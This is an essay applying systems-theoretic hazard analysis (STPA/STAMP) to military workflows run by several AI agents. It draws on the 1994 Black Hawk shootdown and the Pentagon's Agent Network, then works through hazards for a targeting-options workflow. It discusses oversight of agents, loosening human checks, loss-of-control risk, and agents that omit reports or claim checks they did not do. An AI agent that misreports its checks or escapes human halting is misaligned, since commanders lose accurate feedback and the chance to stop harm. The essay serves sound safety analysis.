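# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis for military workflows run by several AI agents

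## How these methods explain accidents, and what a military agent workflow is

Systems-theoretic hazard analysis is a family of engineering methods for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Analysts using these methods study how people, machines and organisations direct and inform one another, because a system can do harm even when every part works as its designers intended. Older methods look mainly for parts that might break. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, set out the accident model behind the systems-theoretic methods in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. She calls the model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and the hazard analysis based on it STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Military headquarters are a new place to try the approach, now that programs running on language models have begun to share staff work with people.

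Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a typical accident of this kind in their handbook on STPA. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly, a little later than usual, in a crosswind. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft by turning engine thrust forward. Because they are dangerous in flight, a software lock keeps them shut until switches on the landing gear register the aircraft's weight. The switches did not register it, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots, who expected them to open as usual, were short of runway and pushed the engines to high power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. By this account, the switches, the lock and the engines all met their specifications.

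### The landing as a control loop

The process here is the slowing of an aircraft on a runway. A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. This process had two controllers, the pilots and the lock's software. A control action is a command, approval, block or assignment that a controller issues. The pilots called for reverse thrust and then for more power, while the software blocked the reversers. Feedback is information about the state of the process, such as the signal from the landing-gear switches. A controller uses feedback to form a process model, which is what it takes to be true of the process. The software's model was a single value, airborne or landed, and that value was wrong. The pilots wrongly believed the reversers were open.

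Both commands made sense given those process models. Blocking the reversers is correct while the aircraft is in the air, and high power is correct once the reversers are open. The commands were dangerous only because of the aircraft's actual state, so analysts using these methods always examine a command together with its context.

A loss is an outcome the people responsible will not accept, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Leaving the runway is a hazard. An aircraft that runs off onto flat grass may hurt nobody, but at Moscow there was an embankment. Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers can do something about an overrun but very little about the terrain. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to prevent the hazard. In this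 case, the aircraft must stay on the runway until it has stopped.

Poor feedback can also cause damage in more ordinary settings. Pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking its pedals, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small nose-down dip that a pilot feels as an aircraft comes to rest, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Stronger pedals or retraining would not have fixed the cause.

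### STAMP

STAMP extends this loop to everything that keeps a system safe. It treats safety as an emergent property, which comes from how the parts interact and cannot be determined by examining each part separately. Accidents happen when the controls do not adequately enforce the safety constraints. Leveson and Thomas use air traffic as an example. If every airline flew the schedule that suited it best, they might all try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, even though no airline would be doing anything wrong. Air traffic control exists to enforce separation between aircraft across the whole airspace, even where that makes a particular flight's route worse.

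"Control" here includes machine interlocks, maintenance procedures, inspections, regulations, insurance contracts and workplace culture. In a military system, the levels of control might run from the safety catch on a weapon, through the operator's checklist and the staff's approval procedure, up to the commander's orders and the department's policy. Each level constrains the one below and depends on reports from it. An investigator using STAMP asks which constraint each level was supposed to enforce, and why its commands or feedback were inadequate. The 1994 shootdown of two US Black Hawk helicopters by American fighters needs this kind of analysis because no single level accounts for it.

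The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why the upper levels matter. The spacecraft's software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs reported a landing. Those sensors were also known to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements left this out. The software engineers started the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program treated the false signals as a touchdown and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The software did what its requirements called for, so a useful explanation has to cover how a known fact about the legs failed to reach the people who wrote those requirements.

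STAMP counts nearly everything that influences a system as control, so someone can describe any accident as inadequate control, and it is hard to imagine an accident that would be evidence against the model. Leveson and Thomas are fairly open about this. They call STAMP a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, and they treat the older chain-of-failures model as a special case of it. The model's value therefore depends on whether the methods built on it help people find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

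### What the older methods look for

The two best-known older methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. An analyst doing an FMEA goes through the parts one at a time and asks how each could fail and what would follow. An analyst drawing a fault tree starts from the accident and asks which events, joined by AND and OR, could produce it. If each event is given a probability, the analyst can calculate the probability of the accident. Both methods suit accidents that follow a chain of events, such as a tank bursting after moisture gets in, the metal corrodes, and the weakened wall gives way under pressure and sends fragments flying. A thicker wall or a barrier interrupts that sequence.

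An FMEA of the Moscow landing would probably include a row for a landing-gear switch that fails to close, with an effect much like the accident, in which the reversers stayed locked on the ground. But recording the cause as a failed switch suggests adding a second switch. That very likely would not have helped on that runway, because the conditions that kept one switch from closing would have kept the other from closing too.

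A fault tree is more flexible, because an analyst can add "soft touchdown in a crosswind" as an event and join it to "pilots assume the reversers are open". But the analyst has to think of that event first, and searching for failures doesn't prompt them to look for events in which everything works.

Leveson and Thomas also warn that adding up separate analyses of the parts gives the right answer only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them. They cite an aircraft whose battery manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to clear the smoke from such a malfunction, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system. Multiplying the probability of a battery malfunction by the probability of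 a smoke system failure would have understated the risk, because the first caused the second.

They add that software and people do not fail at random in the way a probability calculation needs. Language models complicate this argument because their output usually is random, and a tester can measure an error rate. But that rate applies to the inputs used in the test, and in a workflow the inputs are whatever another agent writes, which may differ from those tested.

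This is the case STPA's own developers make against the older methods. They accept that failure-based analysis works well enough for the electromechanical systems it was developed alongside. They also claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, but that claim needs support from people with less at stake.

### STPA, and the word "control"

STPA applies the model in four steps. First, the analysts agree with the people responsible on the losses to prevent, and derive the hazards and safety constraints from these losses. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows the controllers, their control actions and the feedback each controller receives. Third, they identify the contexts in which each control action would lead to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time or continues it for the wrong length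 of time. Fourth, they write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action could come about or how a safe one could fail to be carried out. The analysts can start while the design is still a sketch and refine their work as the design becomes more detailed.

In these methods, "control" has the engineering sense of keeping a process within limits through commands and feedback, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. In the armed forces, the word refers to authority over who may direct which units, and for what. In AI safety, it usually refers to measures meant to keep an AI system from doing harm even if the system is working against its overseers. The engineering sense implies neither rank nor a hostile machine. A program that assigns tasks to other programs is therefore a controller, even though it has no military authority. A colonel with full authority over an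 operation may have rather little control of it in this sense if the reports are late.

### Agent workflows and the Pentagon's Agent Network

An agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through a task in several steps and can use tools. It might search a database, read the results, run a calculation and write a report. In an agent workflow, several agents and people divide a task and pass results to one another. Often one agent or program, called the orchestrator, splits up the task and assigns the parts. Each transfer of a result or a responsibility is called a handoff.

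Much headquarters work involves gathering and summarising information, which people now delegate to AI agents. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, put data specialists on its operations floor during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they produced about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One identified and summarised incoming State Department cables relevant to the command's work, such as those on overflight restrictions. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the past 24 hours' movements for the commander, a job that had previously taken hours for a team of four or five. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* adds that the team used a product called AI Hivemind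 to orchestrate the agents, and cautions that the figures all come from one official. In control-loop terms, the commander's summary is feedback, and the commander's process model for the day starts from it.

The Agent Network is the Pentagon's attempt to do this on a large scale. In January 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, listed it among seven "pace-setting projects" in AI and described it as development and experimentation. The network launched on 25 June, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department's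 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project, and Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command take part. MeriTalk reported that the first uses would be in military decision-making and "predictive targeting", and that units would draw agents from a common network instead of each building its own.

The network builds on work by two companies. One is Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System, which already supports much of American targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen on which a user can pick a target that a vision model has flagged, compare the aircraft or weapons available, order the strike and watch the result. Maven already includes Agent Studio, a tool that gives users interactive assistants. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,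 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had over 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January. Another official credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The other company is Lumbra, a start-up that supplies orchestration software. Wheatley (2026), in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI*, describes one component that traces every claim an agent makes back to its source, so that an expert can check it before anyone decides, and another that tests agents before deployment and monitors them afterwards. The article is a fundraising story that describes the product, and we can't tell from it how well either component works.

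That story, from 10 November 2026, is also among the latest public mentions of the Agent Network. At the launch, the department promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but as of early December there seems to be no public account of where the network is in use or what the tests found. Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the Chief Digital and AI Office would define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for all the pace-setting projects and report at least monthly. Those reports give the top of the control structure feedback on speed, but the department would need other reports as well to enforce a safety constraint from that level.

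Defense One's early report, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, raised two concerns. It cited Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who had argued in 2025 that a language model can perform only so many operations per token, the unit of text it handles, and must therefore go wrong on tasks that need more. I would not put much weight on this, because the limit applies to what a model computes unaided, whereas agents can hand calculations to ordinary software, and summarising cables is not obviously a task that exceeds the limit anyway. The second concern is harder to dismiss. An unnamed defence intelligence security official, who is not part of the Agent Network, said offices across the department were letting people build their own agents, and conceded that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. Defense One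 reported that governing them all will be nearly impossible. An analyst cannot draw the control structure without being able to list the agents in it.

The department's main assurance is that the Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a statement in which Admiral Brad Cooper makes the same promise about AI tools in general. If taken at face value, the assurance establishes who issues the final command, but not what the commander knows at that moment. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about one every four minutes, day and night, and although many people share those decisions, each of them has to rely on what the system shows on the screen. Tracing an agent's claims to their sources helps people check those claims, but doesn't reveal a report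 the agent left out.

The staff around the commander is also shrinking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Many of the 2,000 were presumably moving data between systems by hand. Automating that work loses little except the chance for the person copying out a detection to notice that it looks wrong.

How closely people check the agents can also change. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that a person still checks all of the agents' work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that his staff are deciding, daily and weekly, which tasks the agents may do alone. That loosening is deliberate, but checks can also loosen without anyone deciding that they should, which safety researchers call drift.

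Accidents can also arise between a decision and its execution. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list writing target assignments and execution orders, and sending them to units, among the functions of military decision-support systems. They are describing such systems in general, and the public material on the Agent Network does not make clear whether it will do this. Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which software did something other than what a pilot had decided. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front, as instructed, and chose to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

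## What the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown shows about hazards between units

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear and the crews were experienced. An AWACS, a modified Boeing 707 that carries a large radar and a team of controllers, was responsible for both flights. All the aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a multinational mission to protect Kurdish refugees. Its fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and its helicopters carried people and supplies to Kurdish towns inside the zone. The operation had flown for more than 1,000 days without a major accident.

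Leveson, Allen and Storey tried out STAMP on the shootdown in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, and Leveson gives a longer version of the analysis in *Engineering a Safer World*. She calls the procedure for analysing past accidents CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP). The hazard was mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and firing on it. An analyst using CAST draws the control structure that was supposed to prevent the hazard, then asks STAMP's questions about each level, working upward from the equipment. The reasons people acted as they did often lie a level higher, so the analysis continues past the people closest to the accident.

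### Ten minutes in the no-fly zone

The helicopters entered the zone first, landed at Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq, and then took off for Irbil, much deeper in. The F-15s' job was to search the zone for hostile aircraft before the rest of the day's flights came in. They arrived about an hour after the helicopters had crossed the border. By then the helicopters were flying through mountains, which hid them from the AWACS radar.

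Two minutes into the zone, the lead F-15 pilot picked up a low, slow contact on his radar. He sent it an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, and did not get the answer he expected. He reported the contact to the AWACS, where a controller told him there was nothing at that location. When he called again, a controller said there were radar returns there but did not say they might be friendly. Each F-15 made one pass to look. The lead pilot checked a booklet of silhouettes and decided that he had found two Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman called "tally two". The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, and each F-15 fired one missile, about ten minutes after they had entered the zone.

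### One piece of sky, two chains of command

Several people on the AWACS shared control of the aircraft below. An en-route controller handled flights to and from the zone, a zone controller handled flights inside it, and a senior director supervised both. A separate surveillance section tracked unknown aircraft. The Airborne Command Element, a single officer, represented the air commander on board and could order fighters to break off an engagement. He reported to a Mission Director on the ground, who reported to the headquarters of the operation's air component.

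The helicopters were under a different chain of command and took their missions from the Army's Military Coordination Center, which had its forward headquarters at Zakhu. The air component had "tactical control" of them, meaning it could direct their movements in the zone but not assign their tasks. The two chains met only at Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, the American commander of the whole task force. Nobody below him was responsible for reconciling Army and Air Force arrangements that did not match.

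### Radios and codes

Almost all the equipment worked as intended, but the two services' equipment did not work together. The helicopters were still using the en-route radio frequency, so their pilots could not hear the F-15 pilots describing them as a target. Pilkington later testified that his staff had presented the use of that frequency to him as a safety measure, which an investigator would miss by simply blaming the Black Hawk pilots for failing to change frequency. The F-15s had radios that hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming, and the helicopters could not follow them. One helicopter had an older, incompatible version. The other had the right radio, but the air component would not supply the codes to synchronise it because some other Army helicopters lacked the equipment.

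F-15 pilots could switch their radios to an ordinary mode. The Airspace Control Order, the rulebook for every flight in the operation, listed the aircraft types for which they had to do so, and Black Hawks were not on the list. Letting the helicopters stay on the en-route frequency could have worked if someone had told the fighter pilots, but nobody did.

The identification codes were also mismatched. Aircraft were supposed to change one code on entering the zone, but the helicopters kept the old one. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), later reviewed the Air Force's investigation in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997). GAO staff interviewed over 160 people, including Black Hawk pilots who said they routinely kept the old code and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

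The president of the Air Force's accident board concluded that this wrong code was why the F-15s saw no reply. GAO disagreed, citing a later Air Force analysis. With the settings the pilots described, their equipment should have displayed a reply whatever the code, and the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies at the time. The pilots also queried a second, encrypted mode. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said this mode had shown a friendly reply. Nine days later, he said the reply had lasted only a second and he had taken it for an anomaly. Tests of the equipment did not settle the matter.

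### What the pilots believed

The F-15 pilots had to know who was in the zone and identify an aircraft properly before firing. They believed no friendly aircraft could be there, because the Airspace Control Order barred everyone from entering before the fighters had finished their search. The helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The daily tasking order, which scheduled all flights, listed only "as required" for the Black Hawks' times. Just before entering, the lead pilot checked in with the Airborne Command Element, who told him there was nothing new.

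Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, traced this belief through the morning using a different method, which maps what each person knew at each stage. The pilots knew that a Black Hawk might fly that day, but the schedule, the briefing, the AWACS controllers' answers and the missing electronic replies each made them surer that none was there yet. By the time they flew past to look, they would have needed clear evidence to change their minds. The study drew partly on Leveson's work, so its agreement with her is only partly independent.

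The pilots could learn little from their look at the helicopters. The lead pilot said it lasted three or four seconds, and the wingman said two or three. Each helicopter had six American flags painted on it, but the pilots were probably flying too fast, too high and too far away to see them. The Army had taken the pilots' training photographs of Black Hawks from the ground, and none showed the external fuel tanks that made these helicopters resemble Hinds.

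The wingman later testified that "tally two" meant only that he saw two helicopters. Fighter pilots keep radio calls short, which discouraged the lead pilot from asking what he meant. Their ranks may have made the exchange more awkward, because the lead pilot was a captain and the wingman following his orders was a lieutenant colonel who commanded their squadron.

Investigators disagreed about how much the phrase mattered. The accident board thought the phrase had reasonably misled the lead pilot. The officer who examined the charges against the wingman thought the lead pilot had more likely announced the engagement before he heard the reply. In that case, a clearer reply would have had to stop an attack he had already decided on.

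### How the helicopters disappeared from the screen

The AWACS crew had to track every aircraft in the zone and warn fighters about friendly ones. They had spoken to the helicopters by radio and labelled them on the screen. When the mountains blocked the helicopters' signal, the H that marked them as helicopters vanished from the senior director's display, although the computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and heading. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen at the helicopters' last known position. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds. One minute after the F-15s entered the zone, the en-route controller removed the track.

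The senior director explained at his court-martial why the label was missing. The crew had no signal from the helicopters and had assumed that they had landed. A data link also sent the AWACS picture live to commanders on the ground, and the crew did not want to send them a position they could not vouch for. The crew meant that they did not know where the helicopters were, but anyone who looked at the screen afterwards would have seen no sign of them.

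According to GAO, the AWACS began receiving intermittent replies from the helicopters again about seven minutes before the shootdown, then received unbroken ones for two minutes. For the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. The crew therefore had a few minutes to recognise the helicopters. They marked the returns as unknown and tried to identify them, but nobody warned the F-15s.

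This was the crew's first day working together. They had done only one of their two scheduled simulator sessions, and it used outdated maps and rules and a list of friendly aircraft that left out Black Hawks. Two experienced instructors were aboard to explain local practice, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to read and take a nap. When the helicopter pilots gave their destination by its code name, "Lima", the en-route controller did not know that this meant Irbil and did not look it up. He thought they were still near the border.

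### The missed handoff

The en-route controller should have passed the helicopters to the zone controller when they entered the zone. He never did, so the controller talking to the F-15s did not have the helicopters on his list. Scott Snook, who developed the idea of practical drift from this accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000), blames a failed computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews normally left helicopters with the en-route controller, even when the two controllers sat side by side. There was no written handoff procedure for helicopters, and Leveson and colleagues suggest this habit developed to save effort, since helicopters usually stayed near the border and a crew would have had to hand each one over twice.

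Why-Because Analysis offers one way to test the two explanations. An analyst draws a graph of events and their causes, then checks every link using two tests that Sanders describes in a short guide. In the counterfactual test, the analyst checks whether the effect would still have happened without the cause. In the other, the analyst checks whether the listed causes together make the effect inevitable. If Leveson and colleagues are right about normal practice, the broken terminal fails the counterfactual test, because a crew with a working terminal would not have handed the helicopters over either. The failure may still have mattered, since Leveson and colleagues accept that two controllers sitting together might have mentioned the helicopters in passing. Their explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because repairing the terminal would have left the next crew with no handoff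 procedure.

Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004), in *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, applied Why-Because Analysis to the whole accident, starting from the executive summary of the accident board's report, and compared the result with Snook's causal analysis. The method is meant to make such comparisons possible. Ladkin (2005), in *Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs*, sets out the claim that different groups using it will reach much the same conclusions if they agree on the facts. But the handoff dispute is about what crews normally did, a fact that testing causal links cannot establish. The analysis also depends on what the board chose to include in its summary. Leveson and colleagues, by contrast, classify the flaws at each level without testing each one this way, so their long list of contributing factors gives little sense of which ones the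 accident could not have happened without.

### The commander's evidence

At the levels of command above the AWACS, the main constraint was that pilots and controllers have accurate information about who would be flying. The Army's weekly helicopter schedules were too incomplete to plan from. Its daily updates came too late for the next day's tasking order, and there was no procedure for sending them to the air component. Nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. The task force had lost the person who coordinated between the two sides when the mission changed in 1991, and nobody had taken over the job.

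The F-16 squadron did receive the helicopter schedules, because its leader had made a special effort to get them. His pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. F-15s did not fly such missions, and the leader of the F-15 squadron had not asked for the schedules.

Pilkington flew F-16s and saw the helicopter schedules at F-16 briefings, so he assumed that every squadron had them. He also regularly flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks, where the AWACS seemed to him to be monitoring the flights well. He did more first-hand checking than many commanders do, but it covered only the two places where coordination looked good, and he had no formal reports or audits on the others.

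He did know that he had too little information about the F-15s. He had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, but the commander of the 17th Air Force had told him that none could be spared. He got one after the shootdown. Commanders also added helicopter flight times to the daily tasking order within 24 hours of the shootdown, which suggests that no technical obstacle had kept them off it before.

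### What an inquiry into the pilots would find, and what it would miss

An investigation limited to the F-15 pilots' conduct would still find several problems. The pilots did not report their intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, as the Airspace Control Order required. Leveson and colleagues count this as a breach of the rules of engagement too. The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He had assumed from the helicopters' location that they were Iraqi, and conceded that Hinds there could have been Syrian or Iranian.

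The F-15 pilots also had no need to hurry. The Mission Director said they could have gone back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone. Pilkington thought they rushed because two F-16s were due 10 to 15 minutes behind them and might have claimed the kill. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an Airborne Command Element's order to break off an intercept, and the air component's director of operations had then told the F-15 detachment's representative that the officer's word was final. *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement* treats the pilots' compliance with the rules as contested, but the Airspace Control Order stated the reporting duty clearly.

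The official investigation had already looked beyond the pilots to the organisation before STAMP was applied to the accident. The accident board's chain of causes began with the task force's failure to give clear guidance. GAO criticised the board for leaving out the pilots' duty to report, which it had done partly because it thought the operation had deteriorated so far that such reports might not have been normal practice. The board had also repeated a former commander's mistaken testimony that the Airborne Command Element had no power to intervene. Its attention to the wider system had made it easier to overlook something that two individuals had failed to do.

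GAO did not think these omissions changed the board's conclusion, and said it was hard to know whether a report from the pilots would have changed the outcome. The Airborne Command Element already knew about the intercept. He was considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap, and did not expect the pilots to fire so soon.

A separate Air Force task force of more than 120 people focused more on individual decisions. It concluded that two failures had contributed: the AWACS crew did not give the F-15 pilots an accurate picture, and the F-15 pilots misidentified the helicopters. Both findings are correct, but with different people in those jobs, the fighter pilots would still not have been told about the exception for helicopters, Black Hawks would still have been missing from the radio list, and there would still have been no handoff procedure. Black Hawk pilots testified that they had complained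 in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, that fighters were locking radar onto their helicopters too often. This is fairly good evidence that the danger did not depend on the two F-15 pilots.

The evidence on motives is weaker. The pilots and AWACS crew gave much of their testimony while they faced possible criminal charges, and the pilots' explanations changed within about a week. The Air Force tried only the AWACS senior director, and the court acquitted him. Everyone who analysed the accident also knew the outcome. Leveson and colleagues show that the gaps fit together into an explanation. Doing that afterwards is easier than picking out the same gaps beforehand from all the others in a large operation.

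### Questions for another workflow

An analyst can ask these questions of any workflow that several units, people or programs share:

- Who can grant an exception to a rule, and how do the people relying on that rule find out?
- When someone loses track of an item, does the next reader see that it is missing, or see nothing at all?
- Who is responsible for an item during a handoff, and does the handoff happen in ordinary practice or only in the written procedure?
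- What does a confirmation actually confirm? An agent's "checked" might mean that it compared a claim with its source, or only that it opened the file.
- Which alerts disappear if nobody answers them?
- Does the person who can stop an action hear about it early enough to do so? The Airborne Command Element had the authority, but the pilots acted faster than he expected.
- What makes the person in charge believe that the workflow is working, and would that evidence look any different if a part they never see had stopped?

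## Setting the hazards and drawing who controls what

Suppose a headquarters uses a workflow to prepare options for its commander, who wants to stop rocket fire from the area around a river crossing. Five agents and three people share the work. An orchestrator splits the commander's request into tasks and assigns them. A report summariser condenses incoming reports, and an identification agent identifies each object in them and the side it belongs to. A site-status agent looks up each location on a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, schools and shelters. A drafting agent then writes the options.

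A data steward keeps the protected-site list up to date. The reviewer, a staff officer, reads the draft before the commander does. The commander approves or rejects each option, and an approved option goes to a unit as an order. The reports mention a warehouse near the crossing that held rockets last week, but a relief organisation opened a clinic in it yesterday.

### The losses

Leveson and Thomas begin by asking stakeholders what they value and turning each value into a loss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to agents and adds stakeholders who never use the system. In its example, an agent reschedules meetings for a user who values privacy, so one loss is colleagues learning the reason for a medical appointment. The colleagues value timely news of changes, so another loss is a late notice. In the headquarters workflow,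 the people living near the crossing have the most to lose, but nobody will ask them what they value, so the analysts have to take their interests from the law of war, policy and any staff whose job is to protect civilians.

The analysis covers two losses: an attack kills or injures civilians, and an attack hits friendly forces. The first loss includes all civilian deaths, even though commanders sometimes approve attacks in which they expect civilians to die. Including only deaths beyond what the commander judged acceptable would be a mistake, because the commander bases that judgement on what the workflow presents. If an option left out the clinic, the commander would expect fewer deaths, which would distort the standard for judging the workflow.

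The analysts leave out a third possible loss, in which the operation fails because options arrive late or the workflow rules out a usable site. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to record such exclusions. This one weakens the analysis, since a workflow that blocked every site would pass.

### Three hazards and their constraints

| Short name | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong site | The workflow presents a protected or friendly site as open to attack. | The workflow must not present a protected or friendly site as open to attack. |
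| Old picture | The workflow presents a picture too old for the decision. | The workflow must present a picture recent enough for the decision. |
| No halt | Nobody can halt an approved action when its basis changes. | Someone must be able to halt an approved action whenever its basis changes, until the unit has carried it out. |

Each hazard can lead to either loss and can last for a while. The wrong-site hazard begins when a draft names the warehouse, possibly hours before anyone fires. Hazard states give people time to act, a point stressed in training slides from a USENIX (2025) conference on running large computer services.

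The no-halt hazard closely resembles one in heavy industry. Baumgart and Punnekkat's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* applies STPA to driverless vehicles that carry rock around a quarry. One of the hazards is that people cannot adequately slow, stop or immobilise a machine. An order already on its way to a unit can be just as hard to stop.

Inverting a hazard into a constraint is quick, but the constraint can still lack a number, such as how old a report may be. A week may be acceptable for a bridge when ten minutes is too long for a truck. A single limit for the whole workflow would be simpler, but too loose for trucks or too strict for bridges. Leveson and Thomas leave such limits "TBD" in their aircraft examples, including how soon after landing braking must begin. That is fine at this stage if someone is responsible for setting the limits later.

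Constraints can also state what must happen once a hazard exists. If the workflow has presented the warehouse as open to attack, someone must find out and withdraw the option before the unit acts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of constraint for an AI company that uses its own coding agent. The company's safeguards must match the model's capabilities, and if they don't, the company must detect the mismatch and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

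A constraint shouldn't name a solution. "Add a second site-status agent" is a design decision, and writing it down this early would discourage the analysts from considering alternatives, such as a daily call between the data steward and the relief organisations.

### Correcting a badly written hazard

Someone used to failure-based methods might write the hazard as "The site-status agent fails to match a hospital to the protected-site list", which covers only one way for one component to fail. The warehouse could reach the commander as a target without that failure. The relief organisation may not have told the steward about the clinic, in which case the agent searches the list correctly and finds nothing. The summariser may have dropped the sentence that mentioned patients, or the drafting agent may have used a different building's clearance. Friendly troops could also be sheltering in a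 building that was never a protected site.

The corrected version is the wrong-site hazard in the table, which describes a state of the whole workflow without specifying a cause. Analysts can reintroduce the missed match in the fourth step of STPA as one of several loss scenarios.

Another faulty draft hazard, "The workflow produces an unsafe option", is circular because the list of hazards is supposed to define "unsafe". "The workflow presents a site as open to attack" describes something the workflow must do to be useful. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about "aircraft in flight", which can precede a crash but is not a state that designers want to prevent. "A relief organisation opens a clinic near the crossing" describes an outside condition that the workflow's designers can't control.

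They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards at most and splitting them into sub-hazards later if necessary. Three hazards are few enough for staff to remember. The old-picture hazard will probably need splitting first, because a report about a truck goes out of date much faster than one about a bridge.

### Where to draw the boundary

All three hazards refer to the workflow or to actions that come out of it, so the analysts need to decide what counts as part of it. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. They describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The rule would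 leave the ferries outside the boundary because the company had no control over them, but the analysts still need to ask what conditions the system will meet there.

The narrowest boundary for the headquarters contains only the software, which is five agents and a list. Developers like this boundary because they can change everything inside it. But it leaves the steward's updates as an outside input and the commander's approval as a later event. The analysts could not examine the no-halt hazard, since no agent approves or executes anything. They would probably also treat human approval as a safeguard without studying what the person approving can see.

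Adding the staff lets the analysts ask what the reviewer reads and how much time the commander has. It still doesn't explain why a model started to behave differently on Tuesday, or why news of the clinic never reached the steward. An earlier article for USENIX, a computing association, argues that everyone who develops, operates or oversees a system is part of its control system. The article counts the government and the courts as part of the control system for nuclear reactors and food safety.

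The widest of the three choices adds the company that supplies the language models and the outside organisations that maintain the data behind the list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) shows what this can bring into the analysis. It applies STPA to a type of software tool that uses a language model to do hazard analysis. The controllers include the on-call engineer and a gate that decides whether a report can leave the tool. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and two documents attributed to different versions of the model. A similar mismatch could occur at the headquarters if a supplier's update reached the summariser before the identification agent.

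A wide boundary also leaves out detail, because the drawing has to stay readable. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around a whole AI company, with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. At that scale, the headquarters' five agents might become one box, and the handoffs between them would disappear. The headquarters also has less control over a supplier than over its own reviewer, because it can give the reviewer orders but can only hold the supplier to a contract.

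Carlucci and colleagues also assessed losses from the company's point of view, such as losing intellectual property or control of its own code. They treated loss of life as a matter for society, a stakeholder one level up, because mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. A headquarters that copied this choice might list leaked plans and leave out civilian deaths. It could still include those deaths, because hazards must lie within the system boundary but the harm they lead to can fall outside it. For example, the aircraft designers did not control the Moscow embankment, but hitting it was still a loss.

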